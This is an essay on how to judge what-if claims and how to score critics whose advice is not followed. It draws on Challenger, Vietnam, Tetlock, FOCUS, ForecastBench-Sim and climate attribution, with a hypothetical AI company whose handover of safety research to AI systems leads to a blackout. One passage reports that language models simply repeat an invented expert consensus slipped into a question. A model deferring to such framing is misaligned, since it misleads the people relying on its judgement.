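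The investigation left some questions open. Rainwater may have frozen in the joint, and tests showed that ice could stop the backup ring from sealing. The putty that protected the rings may have delayed the gas pressure that should have pushed them into place. Other joints were about as cold and as tight, and nobody knows whether they were damaged. The test rigs were also much smaller than the real joint. The Commission therefore blamed a design that was too sensitive to several factors, including temperature. Critics who had called the joint unsafe were right about the cause, but there is weaker support for a prediction that cold alone would destroy it.

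### Why the bombing of North Vietnam is harder to judge

In 1964 American officials played SIGMA II, one of a series of war games about Vietnam. The game cast doubt on a plan to bomb North Vietnam until it stopped supporting the insurgency in the South. The Sigma games predicted that the bombing would fail and that the war would be long, costly and divisive at home. The Hoover Institution calls these predictions "strikingly accurate" but finds little evidence that the games influenced policy.

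The forecast of failure was right. According to the Pentagon's secret history of the war, as reported by The New York Times, the government expanded the bombing in 1965 even though its intelligence agencies did not expect it to make Hanoi give up. Within a few months, officials judged the bombing militarily ineffective.

The bombing campaign's failure has at least two possible explanations. Perhaps no amount of bombing would have made Hanoi stop, or perhaps the bombing was too light and escalated too slowly. The campaign would have failed either way, so its failure cannot help us choose between them.

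The warnings from 1964 do not settle it either. War on the Rocks quotes the director of a war game that year as saying North Vietnam could probably absorb any punishment South Vietnam could then deliver by air and commando raids. This leaves open what much heavier American bombing would have done. The press report *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* describes a government study in which the US Army's chief of staff, imagining himself in Hanoi's place, said he would not give in. That is evidence of how an American general expected to react, but Hanoi's leaders might have reacted differently.

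Experience did not end the argument. In a 1966 game, after the United States had greatly escalated the war, players still disagreed about when or how bombing could bring Hanoi to negotiate. President Nixon ordered heavier bombing in 1972, but by then the two sides were already in peace talks and most American troops had left, so the outcome is weak evidence of what the same bombing would have done in 1965. Early withdrawal, the other obvious alternative, was never tried.

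The O-ring investigators could cool a new ring, squeeze it and watch it fail to spring back, because rubber reacts to cold the same way every time. They could repeat the test at many temperatures, and anyone who doubted the results could build another rig. Nobody could return Hanoi's leaders to 1965 to test the effect of heavier bombing. They also learned from each raid, moved supplies and sought help from their allies, so even a second campaign against them would have been a different test.

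The physical failure also left a mark in one place, while a government that refuses to surrender looks much the same whatever its reasons. Private records from Hanoi could help, but leaders do not always tell their colleagues the truth about their motives. Even a frank note that "we would have stopped if they had bombed the dikes" would only be the leaders' guess about a situation they never faced.

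This difference is one of degree. Political decisions sometimes leave excellent evidence, such as a signed order, and some physical failures destroy all the evidence. After the Challenger disaster, engineers could test why the joint leaked, but no experiment could show why managers accepted the risk. Similarly, the AI company's engineers can rerun a saved model, but they can't do the same with the people who checked its work.

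### Finding a smoking gun by searching long enough

Critics of process tracing object that investigators can look through the records first and decide afterwards which ones are incriminating. Suppose the critic's supporters search 50 of the company's files, and each file has a 2% chance of containing something that looks damning by coincidence. They would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of finding at least one such item, even if the flaw had nothing to do with the blackout.

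If the flaw was the cause, one of those files might instead have a 30% chance of containing a damning item, which raises the chance of finding at least one to 74%. Learning only that investigators found something damning therefore multiplies the odds that the flaw was the cause by just 74 ÷ 64, or about 1.2. If the investigators had named that one file in advance and found a damning item there, the factor would have been 15.

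Fairfield and Charman favour moving back and forth between explanations and evidence, as detectives do, over fixing every idea beforehand. If a new explanation turns up, they require investigators to add it to the list and redo the whole analysis. That is reasonable as long as the investigators also count the 49 files that contained nothing, but checking that they did so is much harder than reading a list they wrote before they began.

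Explanations that people think of after the event are less of a problem when someone can run a new test. The Challenger investigators learned only after the accident that water had collected in the joints of an earlier shuttle, but they could then freeze water in a test joint and see what happened. A historian who thinks of a new explanation for Hanoi's behaviour usually has to test it on the same documents that suggested it.

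### Rivals that leave the same traces

A clue can also be much weaker than it looks if the investigator has compared the flaw with the wrong rival explanation. In an example from Fairfield and Charman, police find a suspect's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against its owner if the only other suspect is a stranger to the owner, but far weaker if the other suspect is the owner's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it. Fairfield and Charman therefore advise comparing an explanation with specific rivals, never simply with "something else".

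The checker's message has this weakness. It is strong evidence against the theory that checkers caught the error and managers overruled them. But suppose the gang had used a stolen copy of the model for the attack. The checkers could still have missed the error, and one of them could still have written the message. The message is then equally likely under both explanations, so the ratio is 1 instead of 15. To decide between them, investigators need evidence about which copy the gang used.

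Two explanations can also both be true, as in overdetermination. Fairfield and Charman handle this by adding the combination to the list as a separate explanation. The investigator would then compare three possibilities: the gangs used only the released model, they used only a stolen copy, or they used both.

### When the records are closed or lost

Outside critics often can't see the evidence. The company holds the messages and logs, and it has reason to release only those that support its account. Governments may classify theirs for decades.

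Even innocent losses of records weaken the evidence, and they weaken hoop tests most. Suppose the company's systems delete half of all records at random. Investigators would then find evidence of the long queue 47.5% of the time if the flaw was the cause and 25% of the time otherwise. Finding it still multiplies the odds that the critic was right by 1.9, but failing to find it now multiplies them by 0.7 instead of 0.1. That failure would lower our confidence in the critic from 50% to 41%, rather than to 9% as it would with complete records, so poor records make it much harder for a company to clear itself.

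Duplicate records help investigators establish what happened when one source fails. *The Challenger Accident & Sequence of Major Events* notes that the two launch-pad cameras that would have recorded exactly where the smoke came from were not working, so investigators estimated the position from other cameras. They also recovered engine computers from the sea floor, rinsed and dried the memory units, and read the data.

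### Records an AI company would have to keep

To make a later investigation possible, the company would have to start keeping records before anything went wrong:

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The plan, with the date of each change and the reason for it | Whether staff carried out the plan that the critic attacked |
| All safety research, including rejected papers, and which model produced it | Whether an error was present, and whether many papers shared one mistaken assumption |
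| Who approved each paper, how long they spent on it and who objected | Whether checkers missed the error or managers overruled them |
| Saved versions of the model, with their tools, settings and random-number state | Whether a version repeats the error, and whether someone changed it after the tests |
| Logs of access to the weights and of suspected misuse of the released model | Whether attackers used a stolen copy |

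A government would need similar records of its choices, including the options officials rejected, the forecasts they received, who disagreed, and what they expected to see if the policy was working. We know that American intelligence agencies doubted the bombing of North Vietnam because somebody wrote their judgement down and kept it.

Investigators can use routine records to answer questions that nobody had thought to ask when the records were made. When the Challenger investigators re-examined old X-rays of the external tank, they found an imperfection that the original inspectors had missed. This might have explained the disaster instead. But they found that part of the tank in the wreckage, and the imperfection had not grown.

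Staff may stop writing candid messages if they know that investigators may read them later, so the company should rely mainly on records that its systems create automatically, such as the time between opening a paper and approving it. It could also give an outside auditor copies of these records, along with sealed forecasts in which the critic and the managers each state what they would expect to find after a failure. Nobody could then decide afterwards which records count as evidence, or quietly delete the inconvenient ones.

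### The alternative remains untested

With good records, investigators might show almost beyond doubt that overwhelmed checkers missed the error and that the released model caused the blackout. This would support the critic's causal claim but would not show that the smaller handover was a better plan. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from a development research institute, says the method can explain how a cause produced an effect but "cannot estimate the net effect of an intervention".

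Yet people choose strategies by comparing such effects. The U.S. Army War College's *Counterfactual Reasoning* (2008) argues that every strategy rests on claims about what would happen under the alternatives. Investigators can sometimes support these claims with evidence from other cases. For Challenger, the simplest alternative was to wait for a warmer day. Heat or gas had affected the O-rings on every earlier launch below 61°F, but on only four of the 21 at or above that temperature. No shuttle had been lost before. Waiting would therefore probably have saved that crew, although it would have left the faulty joint in place for later flights.

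The AI company has no earlier launches to consult. It could learn from its logs how long a checker spent on the faulty paper, but not what would have gone wrong under a smaller handover.

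## How accurately can people and models judge what would have happened?

The company's logs cover only the plan it chose, so somebody has to estimate how the smaller handover would have gone. Historians disagree about whether such estimates are worth making. The psychologist Philip Tetlock contrasts two of them in a class published by Edge (2015). E.H. Carr dismissed what-ifs as a parlour game and wanted historians to explain why events unfolded as they did. Robert Fogel, an economic historian, recognised that anyone who names a cause is assuming something about what would have happened without it. On Fogel's view, a critic who blames a flaw and the person judging that critic both have to consider what would have happened without the flaw.

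### Six checks on a what-if

Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed six criteria for a good counterfactual. Suppose someone says, "If the company had handed over only what its staff could check, no serious error would have reached the released model." The criteria would apply like this:

| Criterion | What it requires | What the speaker would have to do |
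|---|---|---|
| Clarity | State exactly what changes and what follows from it | Say how much research stays with people and what counts as a serious error |
| Logical consistency | Make assumptions that fit the change and one another | Not assume the same release date if a smaller handover would slow the research |
| Historical consistency | Alter as few known facts as possible | Leave the staff, the budget and the rivals as they were |
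| Theoretical consistency | Agree with well-established theory | Explain why a lighter workload would help people notice this kind of error |
| Statistical consistency | Agree with well-established statistics | Use measured rates at which checkers miss errors |
| Projectability | Yield predictions that someone can test on other evidence | Predict that teams with lighter workloads will catch more planted errors |

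Historical consistency, also known as the minimal-rewrite rule, limits how much else a counterfactual can change, so that the outcome can be attributed to the alternative being judged. If the smaller handover would have succeeded only with twice the budget and slower rivals, we would learn little about the handover from its success. But some political scientists consider criteria like these too restrictive, and a strategist's real alternatives may be large changes. A critic could sensibly have recommended not training the model at all, even though that would have changed years of the company's history.

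A claim can also meet all six criteria and be false. Someone else might say that the smaller handover would have delayed the company until a careless rival released something worse. A careful version of that claim could meet the criteria too, and we could not use them to decide which of the two claims to believe.

### Forecasts that were almost right

Tetlock also studied what experts say when their forecasts turn out wrong. In work published in 1998 and 1999, he asked specialists to forecast political events, such as whether the Soviet Communist Party would hold on to power and whether Canada would break up, and went back to them once the outcome was clear. Only 45% of the forecasts they had made with at least 80% confidence came true.

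Few of the specialists who were wrong decided that they had misunderstood the world. Some said an unforeseeable event had interfered, or that only their timing was wrong. Others said their prediction had almost come true. For example, those who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to survive could point to the hardliners' attempted coup of August 1991, and those who had expected Canada to break up, to the Quebec referendum of 1995, which the separatists lost by just over one percentage point.

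These defences are sometimes reasonable, since the Quebec vote really was close. But the specialists whose forecasts had come true rarely said that they had almost been wrong, even though a close vote should weaken confidence in a correct forecast about as much as it excuses a wrong one.

Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that professional observers of world politics were more likely to deny that history could easily have gone another way if they were strongly committed to a general theory and liked their explanations settled. For instance, a firm believer in nuclear deterrence would tend to deny that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 nearly ended in war. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that commitment to a theory caused the denial. Some observers may have studied the crisis first, found it less dangerous than people say, and come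 to believe in deterrence for that reason.

### What happens when experts imagine more alternatives

One remedy might be to have experts imagine the alternatives in detail. Tetlock and Lebow tested this too. In one experiment, experts looked back at each day of the missile crisis and judged how likely it then was to end peacefully and how likely it was to end more violently. Some of them first divided the violent endings by whether the fighting spread beyond the Caribbean, how many people died and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. Another experiment covered the West's rise to world power and how it might not have happened.

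Experts who worked through the detailed alternatives became less certain that history had to turn out as it did, but they went too far. Their probabilities that a crisis would end peacefully and that it wouldn't should have added up to 100%, but they added up to more. Each alternative seemed plausible while the experts were thinking about it, and they didn't lower the probabilities of the other endings enough to compensate.

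The same thing could happen to someone judging the AI company's critic. Suppose the judge first gives a 70% chance that the smaller handover would have gone well. Asked about particular ways it could have gone badly, the judge gives 25% to checkers missing the error anyway, 20% to a rival releasing something worse and 15% to managers abandoning the plan halfway and rushing. If those three failures don't overlap, the four chances should total no more than 100%, but they total 130%. We could divide them all by 1.3, which lowers the chance of success to 54%. Or we could keep the three detailed estimates and conclude that the chance of success was only 40%. Either method makes the judge's answers consistent, but neither shows which of 70%, 54% and 40% is closest to the truth.

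Nobody can check how accurately people judge what would have happened in real history. Tetlock and Lebow could show that experts contradicted themselves, but they could not compare anyone's answer with a Cuban missile crisis that had gone differently. The political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman had already written about getting around this problem by rerunning history on a computer, in a chapter of Tetlock and Belkin's book.

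### FOCUS and the worlds that could run twice

When an intelligence agency misses something important, it usually holds a review and draws lessons. Each lesson assumes that a different method would have worked better. *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, a programme description from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, says there was little evidence that these lessons were usually right. IARPA therefore had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations, "because we can't re-run history in the real world".

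The first round used four simulations, according to an account in Quartz. In the strategy game Civilization V, computer players built rival empires. CritterWorld simulated the spread of species, ReconBlindChess was a chess-like game, and PurplePox simulated an epidemic. The researchers showed each team what had happened in one run and asked what would have happened if something had been different. The researchers could then make that change, run the simulation many times and measure its average effect.

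In one case, forecasters received a 57-page report on a game of Civilization in which the Inca had become the strongest empire by turn 500. They were asked what would have happened if the river around the Inca capital had dried up at the start. Ezra Karger, then a doctoral student in economics, began without reading the report. His team had run 50 games with six civilisations each, which gave 300 examples of how large a population usually grew. Elaine Rich, a retired pharmacist, began by summarising the report in about 200 words. They turned to the river only after these first steps, asking teammates who knew the game and reading players' forums. They also considered whether a weaker Inca might do better because other empires would attack a more threatening rival.

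| Team | Who took part | First-round accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment | 30 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events | 0.6 standard deviations above the control group |
| Raytheon BBN | Volunteers from the public who had passed tests of intelligence and personality | 0.37 standard deviations above the control group |
| Charles River Analytics | A research company's team | About the same as the control group |
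| Control group | Students training to be intelligence analysts | The baseline |

If the control group's scores followed a bell curve, Good Judgment's score would be better than about 73% of those scores and Raytheon's better than about 64%. The lead is clear but not huge. It is also only a lead over students, and does not measure how close anyone came to the truth.

The scores also don't show why the better teams did better. Good Judgment selected people for their records. Raytheon screened its volunteers, asked them for 40 hours of work over two weeks, and had them alternate between working alone and comparing notes so that they would not agree too soon. We therefore can't separate the effects of talent, effort and method in either team's score. A purpose-built procedure does not seem to have been enough by itself. Charles River Analytics' *The "What If" Continuum* describes a $4.5 million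 effort to help analysts reason about several possible paths, and the team scored about the same as students with no extra training.

PurplePox was the hardest of the four. The teams had data from one county on a fictional island and had to estimate how the disease would have spread across the whole island if schools had closed early. Good Judgment's forecasters, who had consulted volunteer epidemiologists, were the most accurate. The epidemiologists also made their own estimates, but the psychologist Barbara Mellers, one of the team's researchers, told Quartz that these were "way off". There were only a few volunteers, but their expertise evidently did not guarantee accurate estimates.

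The Raytheon team's later paper, *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues), covers another competition within the programme, in which teams of three spent 12 hours over six days on 18 what-if questions about a simulated game. It compares ways of combining the three people's answers. Counting each person's first estimate as well as the final one worked best. Giving more weight to people who had been accurate about the factual outcome made the result slightly worse. If that held up in larger studies, it would mean that accuracy about the factual outcome is a poor guide to who can judge what would have happened. But the differences were tiny, and the researchers gave no margins of error. In its summary of the whole programme, IARPA says the programme helped analysts answer such questions correctly, but gives no figures to compare with the first-round scores.

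### Good advice from a poor map

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set research teams a harder task in its Ground Truth programme. They had to work out the rules of an artificial society as well as forecast what it would do. *The Ground Truth program* (Naugle, Russell and colleagues, 2022) describes four such societies: a city, a system of financial governance, a region facing a disaster and a country in conflict. The teams could request surveys and experiments, but they had no contact with the people who wrote the simulation software.

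Each team took three tests. In the first, it mapped which variables affected which others. In the second, it made predictions, including some about what would follow if something changed. In the third, it recommended actions to reach a goal, such as fewer casualties, and the programmers simulated those actions to see what happened.

The teams' causal maps were poor. At best, 43% of the links a team drew were real, and no team found more than 27% of the links that existed. The teams often did much better at predicting events and recommending actions. Depending on the society and the round, between 4% and 75% of their predictions fell within the acceptable range, as did between 25% and 100% of their recommendations. The organisers found no significant relationship between how well a team mapped a society's causes and how well it then predicted events there, but only two teams took all the tests,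 so they could easily have missed one. They also found no sign that more data helped.

A critic of an AI strategy could likewise recommend a better plan without understanding what was wrong with the old one.

*Does big data serve policy?* (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022) is one team's account of its own work studying a simulated society. The variables had familiar names, which misled the team into expecting the simulated society to resemble real ones in ways it did not. They assumed that some features had to exist because human behaviour seemed to make no sense without them, and overlooked others, such as hunger, because they were so ordinary. They made more progress when separate groups worked on the same problem with competing methods. People who argue about AI strategy also borrow familiar words, such as "arms race" and "deterrence", and may adopt the assumptions that come with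 them.

### A saved game with one thing changed

Karger later helped to build a test of this kind for AI models. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, use Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. It works as follows:

1. Computer players play to turn 60, and the researchers save the game.
2. The forecaster reads a report on that moment, with tables, maps and a history of events.
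3. The researchers copy the saved game and change one thing. They either switch a civilisation's government to a republic or add 500 gold to its treasury.
4. The forecaster learns of the change and gives probabilities for events at later turns, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240.
5. The altered game continues, and the researchers compare the forecasts with what happens in it.

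The Brier score measures the accuracy of a yes-or-no forecast as the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the score is 0.1² = 0.01. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.9² = 0.81. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Lee and colleagues first tested models on unaltered games. Nine models from 2025 had average scores between 0.220 and 0.313, and some did worse than if they had always answered 50%. The models had almost no trouble finding facts in the report, so their errors came from poor forecasting rather than misreading.

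In the altered games, the researchers compared each model's forecast before and after it learned of the change. All nine models' forecasts moved closer to what happened, by a modest average of 0.029 to 0.057 for the new government and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. In a separate check, a tenth model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.169 without any condition and 0.165 when the researchers added an "if" clause that changed nothing. With the real change of government, its score rose to 0.360, which is much worse than always answering 50%. Lee and colleagues see this rise as evidence that the model responded to the content of the change and not merely to the word "if".

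Ten people also took part in a pilot with 24 questions about numbers in two unaltered games. Their average forecast scored 0.154 on a measure where lower is better, slightly worse than the 0.152 they would have scored by spreading the probability evenly over all the answers. They were members of the public doing a demanding task, so we can infer little from this about what trained forecasters could do.

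The test leaves out part of what a judge of the company's critic has to do. Forecasters in ForecastBench-Sim know nothing about what happened after the change, but the judge knows that the full handover ended in a blackout and has to decide how much of that knowledge would still apply under a smaller handover. For example, if the AI systems made a particular error, the judge might reasonably assume that they would have made it under either plan. FOCUS came closer to the judge's task, because its forecasters had read what happened in the original game.

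Luck also affects the scores. Each altered game runs once, so a model that correctly gives an event a 30% chance will score poorly whenever that event happens. Lee and colleagues propose running each altered game many times with different random numbers and comparing the forecast with how often the event occurs.

### Language models on policies from the past

Simulated games have known answers but are not real policies. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested AI models on 40 cases in which economists and other social scientists had already measured a real policy's effect. In one, a daycare centre began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents were late afterwards, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for.

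He asked four models about each case in five ways, ten times each, for 8,000 answers. Fourteen cases required a yes or no answer. The other 26 had three possible answers (an increase, a decrease or no significant change), so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

| Model | All 40 cases | Three-way cases with a surprising result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.3% | 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.8% | 73.5% |
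| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.6% | 43.2% |

The wording of the request affected accuracy even more than the choice of model did. On the three-way cases, models answered 72% correctly when asked a plain question and 93% when asked to reason step by step. When He added an invented claim that analysts agreed the policy had had no effect, accuracy fell to 34%, about as good as guessing. If someone asks a model whether a critic was right and mentions that most experts think not, the model may just repeat that opinion.

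Asking the models each question ten times and taking the most common answer raised overall accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because the models tended to repeat the same mistakes.

He argues that models struggle when the truth is counter-intuitive, but the evidence for this is mixed. On the three-way cases, models were right about 69% of the time when the result was surprising and 68% when it was obvious. However, step-by-step reasoning helped less on the surprising cases, improving accuracy by 14 percentage points, compared with 27 on the obvious ones. Deciding which cases were surprising was also partly subjective. He classified them, and the three other people who checked his classification agreed with one another only moderately.

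A bigger problem for our purpose is that the models' training data may have included the answers. He deliberately chose studies prominent enough to be in it. Accuracy did not depend on how often a study had been cited, which He takes as a sign that the models were not just repeating published results. But if all 40 studies are well known, we would not expect citations to make much difference. GPT-5.2's 96% therefore shows that it can give the right answer about policies whose effects researchers have published, but nobody has published the effect of the smaller handover.

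### Does the skill carry over to AI strategy?

Some evidence suggests that skill at judging outcomes carries over from one setting to another. The Good Judgment forecasters had earned their reputation on real politics and then won in games that several of them had never played. In ForecastBench-Sim, models that did well on unaltered games also tended to do well on a separate test about real events. The correlation was 0.43 across 30 models, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect match. It fell from 0.63 for questions 30 turns ahead to 0.17 for questions 150 turns ahead. More capable models also do better on both tests, which might account for much of the link. Both tests used ordinary forecasting questions rather than questions about what would have happened if something had been different.

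Don Moore, a psychologist who had worked with Good Judgment but not on FOCUS, doubts that the skill is general. Moore's research suggests that people who learn not to be overconfident about one subject can remain overconfident about others.

The games also provided past examples and stable conditions, which AI strategy lacks. Karger could start with 300 examples of how civilisations usually develop, but there is no similar set of examples of companies handing over their safety research. Freeciv's rules stay the same throughout, and its computer players follow fixed rules. Lee and colleagues warn that skill at such a game may not transfer to settings where opponents adapt as people do. A real AI company's rivals adapt constantly, and their technology changes too.

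Disasters may be especially hard to judge. Lee and colleagues report that, at the longest ranges, the true treasury figure fell below the models' low estimate about half the time, when it should have done so only 10% of the time. The models badly underestimated how often things would go very wrong. If people have the same weakness, they will be too sure both that a smaller handover would have avoided catastrophe and that the full one was safe.

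The company could at least find out which judges deserve more trust on related questions. Before giving half of its research teams extra checkers, it could ask each judge to predict how many more planted errors those teams will catch than the others. It could also ask for predictions before restoring a saved AI researcher with a misleading result removed from its history. A judge who did well on 50 such questions would deserve more trust about the smaller handover than one who did badly. But none of these questions involves a rival's response, which may decide whether the smaller handover would have been safer.

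### How scientists attribute a single heatwave

Climate science provides the best example of a counterfactual that people have good reason to believe. Because nobody can observe the weather on an Earth without industrial emissions, scientists long said they could not blame climate change for any single event. In the summer of 2003, extreme heat killed tens of thousands of people in Europe. In 2004, Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Myles Allen showed how to say something more useful about the role of climate change in such an event.

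"Human contribution to the European heatwave of 2003" set a threshold for average summer temperature over a large part of Europe and the Mediterranean. The summer of 2003 had exceeded it, but no earlier summer in records going back to 1851 had. The paper used a climate model to simulate the world with all known influences on the climate, and again with only natural ones, such as volcanoes and changes in the sun. It checked the model against measured temperatures, then estimated how often a summer would exceed the threshold in each world. It concluded, with more than 90% confidence, that human influence had at least doubled the risk.

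Some invented numbers show how the calculation works. Suppose 20 of 1,000 simulated summers exceed the threshold with human influence and 5 of 1,000 do so without it. The heatwave is then four times as likely because of human influence, and the share of the risk that human influence accounts for is

(0.020 − 0.005) / 0.020 = 75%.

This is the same formula as Tian and Pearl's lower bound on the probability of necessity. If there is no confounding and human influence never prevents such a heatwave, there is a 75% chance that this one would not have happened without human influence. Unlike the AI company's critic, climate scientists can rule out confounding, because they set the greenhouse gas levels in the model themselves and change nothing else.

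Even so, the answer depends on the exact question. One group of scientists concluded that the 2010 heatwave in Russia was mainly natural, and another that the record temperatures would probably not have occurred without global warming. In 2012 Friederike Otto and colleagues showed that both could be right. Natural variation accounted for most of the heatwave's intensity, but warming had made a heatwave of that intensity about three times as likely. Similarly, two people can seem to disagree about Petrov's false alarm because they are talking about different numbers.

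### Why nobody has a comparable model of AI politics

People have good reason to trust climate models about conditions nobody has observed, because scientists have tested the models thoroughly against real observations. The models rest on physical laws that scientists can check in a laboratory. Closely related models produce weather forecasts, which meteorologists compare with the actual weather every day. Scientists can also occasionally test a hypothetical prediction against a natural event. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, James Hansen and colleagues used a climate model to predict the dust and gas would cool the world by about half a degree Celsius, and the world then cooled by roughly that much.

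The models still have weaknesses despite these tests. They have underestimated how fast extreme heat is increasing in western Europe, and scientists are much less confident in attributing storms and droughts to climate change than in attributing heat. Researchers know about these weaknesses because they can compare the models with measurements.

Simulating Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China, would require knowing how each government would react to suspected cheating, which can't be worked out from the laws of physics. It would also require knowing how much faster AI systems would do AI research with more hardware. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the hardware makes an intelligence explosion five times faster. That may be reasonable, but there is no earlier explosion to compare it with.

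Modelers would also have few chances to correct mistakes. Forecasters can check a weather model against new measurements every day, while a model of arms control between AI powers might get one test in a decade. The governments could also read the results and change their behavior. For example, a simulation showing that China would gain by cheating might make the United States leave the deal.

Researchers could still build such a model, perhaps with AI systems playing the officials, and run it 10,000 times. If the deal collapsed in 3,000 runs, random variation between runs would make the 30% estimate uncertain by only about one percentage point. The real uncertainty would be far larger, because every run would share the same untested assumptions about how officials behave.

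Parts of a strategy are easier to model. The AI company could simulate how research papers pile up in its checkers' queue, using the rate at which papers arrive and the time people take to read them. Every week, it could compare the simulation with the real queue and correct the simulation. After a year, the company might have good reason to trust the simulation's estimate of the queue under a smaller handover. Somebody would still have to judge whether the checkers would have used the extra time to find the error.

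## Can critics be scored when their advice is not followed?

A company makes many decisions, and its critics offer advice on most of them. Even if nobody can tell what would have happened in any one case, the whole record might show which side knew more. Babichenko works out mathematically when this is possible. The paper's main example is a government that makes decisions and an opposition that recommends alternatives, while the public sees only the results of what the government did.

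In each round of the model, a decision-maker picks an option and an adviser recommends one. Everyone sees the result of the option picked, but if the adviser recommended a different one, nobody learns how it would have turned out. One of the two knows everything the other knows, plus something that sometimes changes which option looks best. An outside observer uses the choices, recommendations and results to try to work out which of them knows more.

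### Opposite situations with identical records

Suppose our AI company now decides project by project whether to keep safety research with its staff or hand it to AI systems. Keeping a project is always worth 2 points. Handing it over is worth 3 points if the work turns out sound and 1 point if it doesn't, so the company should hand over any project with more than a 50% chance of sound work. The numbers come from an example by Babichenko in which both sides honestly choose what looks best to them.

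Three kinds of project are equally common. The percentages are the chance that a handover would succeed:

| What the two sides do | If the adviser knows more | If the company knows more |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the project and adviser agrees | Company thinks 40%, adviser knows it is 0% | Both correctly think 40% |
| Company keeps the project but adviser would hand it over | Company thinks 40%, adviser knows it is 80% | Adviser thinks 60%, company knows it is 40% |
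| Company hands the project over and adviser agrees | Both correctly think 80% | Adviser thinks 60%, company knows it is 80% |

The less informed side gives two kinds of project the same figure because it can't tell them apart.

In both columns, we would expect the company to keep five of 15 projects with the adviser's agreement, keep five against the adviser's advice and hand over five, of which four succeed. But the advice on the five disputed projects is good if the adviser knows more and bad if the company does. Handing them over would have earned an average of 2.6 points each in the first case and 1.8 in the second, compared with 2 for keeping them. Watching 15,000 projects would not help, because each combination of choice, advice and result is as common in one column as in the other.

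### What changes when both sides want to win

Babichenko then assumes that each side cares only about being named the better-informed one. The observer uses a scoring test, awarding points in each round based on the choice, the recommendation and the result, and naming a winner from the average. If neither side sees the other's choice before making its own, the observer can identify the better-informed side in the long run with a suitable scoring test. This works for any number of options, even if the options change from round to round.

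With two options, the decision-maker's score rises by the value of the result when the choice matches the adviser's recommendation and falls by that value when it does not. The decision-maker wins if the average score is zero or more.

Suppose both sides know that option A is worth 9 points and option B is worth 1. A decision-maker who usually picked A would lose badly, because the adviser would keep recommending B. To break even, the decision-maker has to pick A just 10% of the time, which makes the two options' stakes equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). Now suppose the adviser alone learns that in this round the values are reversed. The decision-maker still picks A 10% of the time, so the adviser recommends A, and the decision-maker's expected score is

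0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 9 = −8.

A decision-maker who knows at least as much as the adviser can always break even by choosing the right mixture. One who knows less will sometimes choose the wrong mixture, and the adviser can exploit that.

The test's drawback is that the decision-maker chose B 90% of the time even when both sides knew that A was worth 9 points, so the public got an average of only 1.8 points. Babichenko proves that with two options, no scoring test can both find the better-informed side and guarantee the public more than the half of attainable welfare that a decision-maker could get by tossing a coin.

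More elaborate tests can avoid this loss. For instance, the observer could run the contest only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and reward good results in all the others. The contest rounds become so rare that they have almost no effect on the average result in the long run, and the observer can make the chance of naming the wrong side as small as they like. But the first 100 rounds would contain only ten contests.

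### When one side answers the other

If either side sees the other's choice before making its own, no scoring test can identify the better-informed side in general. Such a test would need a score that changes sign exactly where one option becomes better than the other. That point depends on the results of both options, but each round shows the result of only one.

As an exception, the order matters when one option is safe, with a result everybody knows in advance, and the other is risky.

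If the adviser speaks first, a simple test works. Only rounds in which the company takes the risk count. In those rounds, the adviser gains the difference between the two results if the advice was right and loses it if the advice was wrong. With our company's numbers, the difference is 1 point either way. The adviser wins if their average score is zero or more. An adviser who knows more than the company can give the best advice every time and won't lose on average. But a company that knows more than the adviser can take the risk exactly when it knows the advice is wrong, even handing over projects it expects to fail to embarrass the adviser who recommended doing so.

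If the company chooses first, no scoring test works, even with a safe option. The company can keep every project with its staff, and then an adviser who knows that some should go to the AI systems will never have a result to cite as evidence.

Babichenko also considers other kinds of test for a company that moves first and always does what looks best. None of these is reliable, because an ignorant adviser can imitate a knowledgeable one. Suppose the knowledgeable adviser learns, for each project the company keeps, whether a handover would have succeeded. The ignorant adviser can make up answers with the same proportions of successes and failures. Those projects are never handed over, so no outcome can show that the answers were made up.

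### Which result applies to critics of a published plan

Critics usually respond after a company or government has announced its plan, so the decision-maker has moved first and the negative results apply. An organisation could reverse the order by having its red team file a recommendation before managers choose. That would help only if everybody agreed on what the cautious option would lead to. Keeping research with human staff does not meet this condition, because a careless rival might release something worse in the meantime.

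Still, a critic who calls a bold plan reckless is easier to score than one who calls a cautious plan timid. If the company goes ahead with a full handover, observers will at least see how it turns out.

The other difficulty is that these results apply to long records. Babichenko gives a version of the test for a fixed number of rounds. If the adviser knows more and can win an average of δ points a round, the proof guarantees that the test is reliable after 16/δ⁴ rounds. That is 256 rounds if δ is half a point and 160,000 if it is a tenth of a point. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the company's full handover is a single round lasting two years. Babichenko also assumes that results appear immediately, and expects delays to make the problem harder.

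In a real dispute, each side probably knows things the other doesn't. For example, the company knows how tired its checkers are, and the critic may know more about how similar arrangements have failed elsewhere.

### Forecasting what the company actually does

The negative results depend on the two sides revealing what they know only through choices and recommendations. Babichenko avoids them by asking both sides to forecast the result of the option the decision-maker takes, so that the observer can compare their average squared errors. An adviser who doesn't yet know what the decision-maker will do can forecast the result of each option, and only the forecast for the chosen option is scored.

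Squared error rewards honesty. If a critic believes that a plan has a 60% chance of failing and forecasts 60%, the expected squared error is

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

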